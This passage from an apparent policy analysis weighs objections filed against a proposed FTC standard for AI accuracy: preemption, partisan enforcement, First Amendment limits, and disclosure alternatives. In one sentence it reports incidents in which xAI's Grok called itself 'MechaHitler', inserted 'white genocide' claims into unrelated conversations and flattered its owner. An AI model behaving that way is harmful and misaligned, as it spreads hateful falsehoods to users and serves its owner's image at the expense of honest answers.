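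Many commenters rejected the FTC's claim that it could override state law. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation recalled that the Federal Communications Commission issued a policy statement on internet freedom in 2005 and later tried to enforce its principles against Comcast. A federal appeals court threw out the commission's order in 2010 because a policy statement gives an agency no new authority. NetChoice pointed out that even the Justice Department avoided the preemption argument when it joined xAI's case against Colorado.

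### Which objections would defeat a neutral standard?

Some of the opposition was about the Trump administration in particular. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation expected the FTC to favour the administration's political friends. In 2025 xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler", raised "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and praised Elon Musk extravagantly. The groups knew of no FTC investigation into this behaviour, and the Defense Department awarded xAI a $200 million contract shortly after the first of these incidents. Trump, by contrast, called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". The Consumer Federation of America criticised the removal of two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, and wanted the agency to have bipartisan membership again.

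At least one political criticism was unfair. The proposal referred to developers who distort facts in order to correct historical injustices. Jindia and colleagues quoted it without the words that made this clear, and asked how telling a customer about slavery could be deceptive, a claim that was not in the proposal.

The free-market groups' opposition is more likely to be principled, because they objected to a power held by an administration whose views on state AI laws they largely share. The Washington Legal Foundation feared that a later FTC would use the power against AI systems that praised free markets. Purnell and Thierer thought the proposal would also weaken the administration's complaints about European censorship of American companies. They compared AI to video games, which can promote political values without disclosing them before a sale.

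The table sets out which objections would remain under an independent judge, and which under a rule that covered only checkable facts.

| Objection | With an independent judge | With a limit to checkable facts |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal targets one side's ideas | Mostly answered | Mostly answered |
| The FTC would favour its political friends | Answered | Remains |
| The FTC has no power to override state law | Remains | Remains |
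| Accuracy has no clear meaning | Remains | Mostly answered |
| Government may not rebalance private speech | Remains | Mostly answered |
| A notice would force companies to criticise themselves | Remains | Answered if the notice gives only a measured error rate |
| A statement does not lose protection merely by being false | Remains | Remains |

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that even a politically neutral accuracy rule would be unconstitutional, because it would stop people from building AI systems around their own views. This last objection would be the most serious for the standard that Evans and colleagues proposed, if Congress or a state made it compulsory. It has little force for a question about a registration deadline. But after *Alvarez*, a law that punished every negligent falsehood by an AI system would still be vulnerable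 to a constitutional challenge, because it would penalise statements that had harmed nobody.

A legislature could reduce that risk by tying the rule to some further harm, as laws on fraud, defamation and tenant screening do. The same three groups accepted that Trump's order on federal purchases of AI may well be lawful, since the government can usually choose what it buys. The First Amendment does not restrict private bodies, so an industry group could certify truthful systems without raising these constitutional questions.

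### What the opponents would accept

NetChoice would accept scrutiny of output that a system presents as fact and that a consumer would reasonably rely on as objective truth. This would cover a chatbot's answer about a medicine or a voting rule, but not fiction, moral questions or open scientific disputes. This is a real concession, but NetChoice was discussing deception, so honest mistakes would still go unpunished.

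The group also wanted a safe harbor for companies that follow a state law in good faith and tell users so at the point of access. That would reassure companies operating in Colorado, but it would remove most of the pressure on Colorado's law, and applying that pressure was one of the proposal's main purposes. The group also wanted the FTC to promise not to punish past conduct.

The Association for Competitive Technology would accept enforcement based on evidence about a company's particular claims, design choices and effects on consumers. It asked the FTC to protect developers that clearly disclose their safety filters, openly design a product to be brief or to suit a certain reading level, or accurately describe a product built on someone else's model. A standard could accommodate all of this and still penalise false answers to factual questions, provided it allowed systems to decline to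 answer.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation would accept several kinds of disclosure. The government could require model cards, short documents that describe a model in a common format, like nutrition labels, or require developers to publish a model's standing instructions. The instructions already exist, so publishing them would not force a company to adopt the government's opinion of its product. In a 2026 study, 89 per cent of participants supported some disclosure of this kind. But standing instructions would not reveal everything, because a developer can also shape a model through training. Jindia and colleagues also preferred transparency and audits.

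FDD asked the FTC to require a different kind of disclosure, a label on answers that rely heavily on sources from an adversarial government. Its own research had found that state-aligned media appear too often in American models' answers about international conflicts, partly because these outlets publish a great deal and do not charge readers. FDD also asked the FTC to treat records of where a developer's data came from as support for the developer's accuracy claims. The label would not show whether an answer was true. A developer could apply it fairly easily when a chatbot cites a web page, but it would be much harder when the model learned something in training from thousands of sources.

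These positions are compatible with a modest rule. A company could publish its error rate on a test of factual questions, with refusals not counted as errors, and the FTC could sue if the figure was false. The developer would have to give deployers accurate information about the model, and deployers would be responsible for what they told the public. The rule would not require anyone to decide what caused Reagan's victory or whether a chatbot was "truth-seeking".

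Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation think today's benchmarks are too unreliable for the government to require, though better ones might be reliable enough later. Until then, they would use benchmarks to check claims that companies choose to make. A company worried about lawsuits could avoid these checks by publishing no figures.
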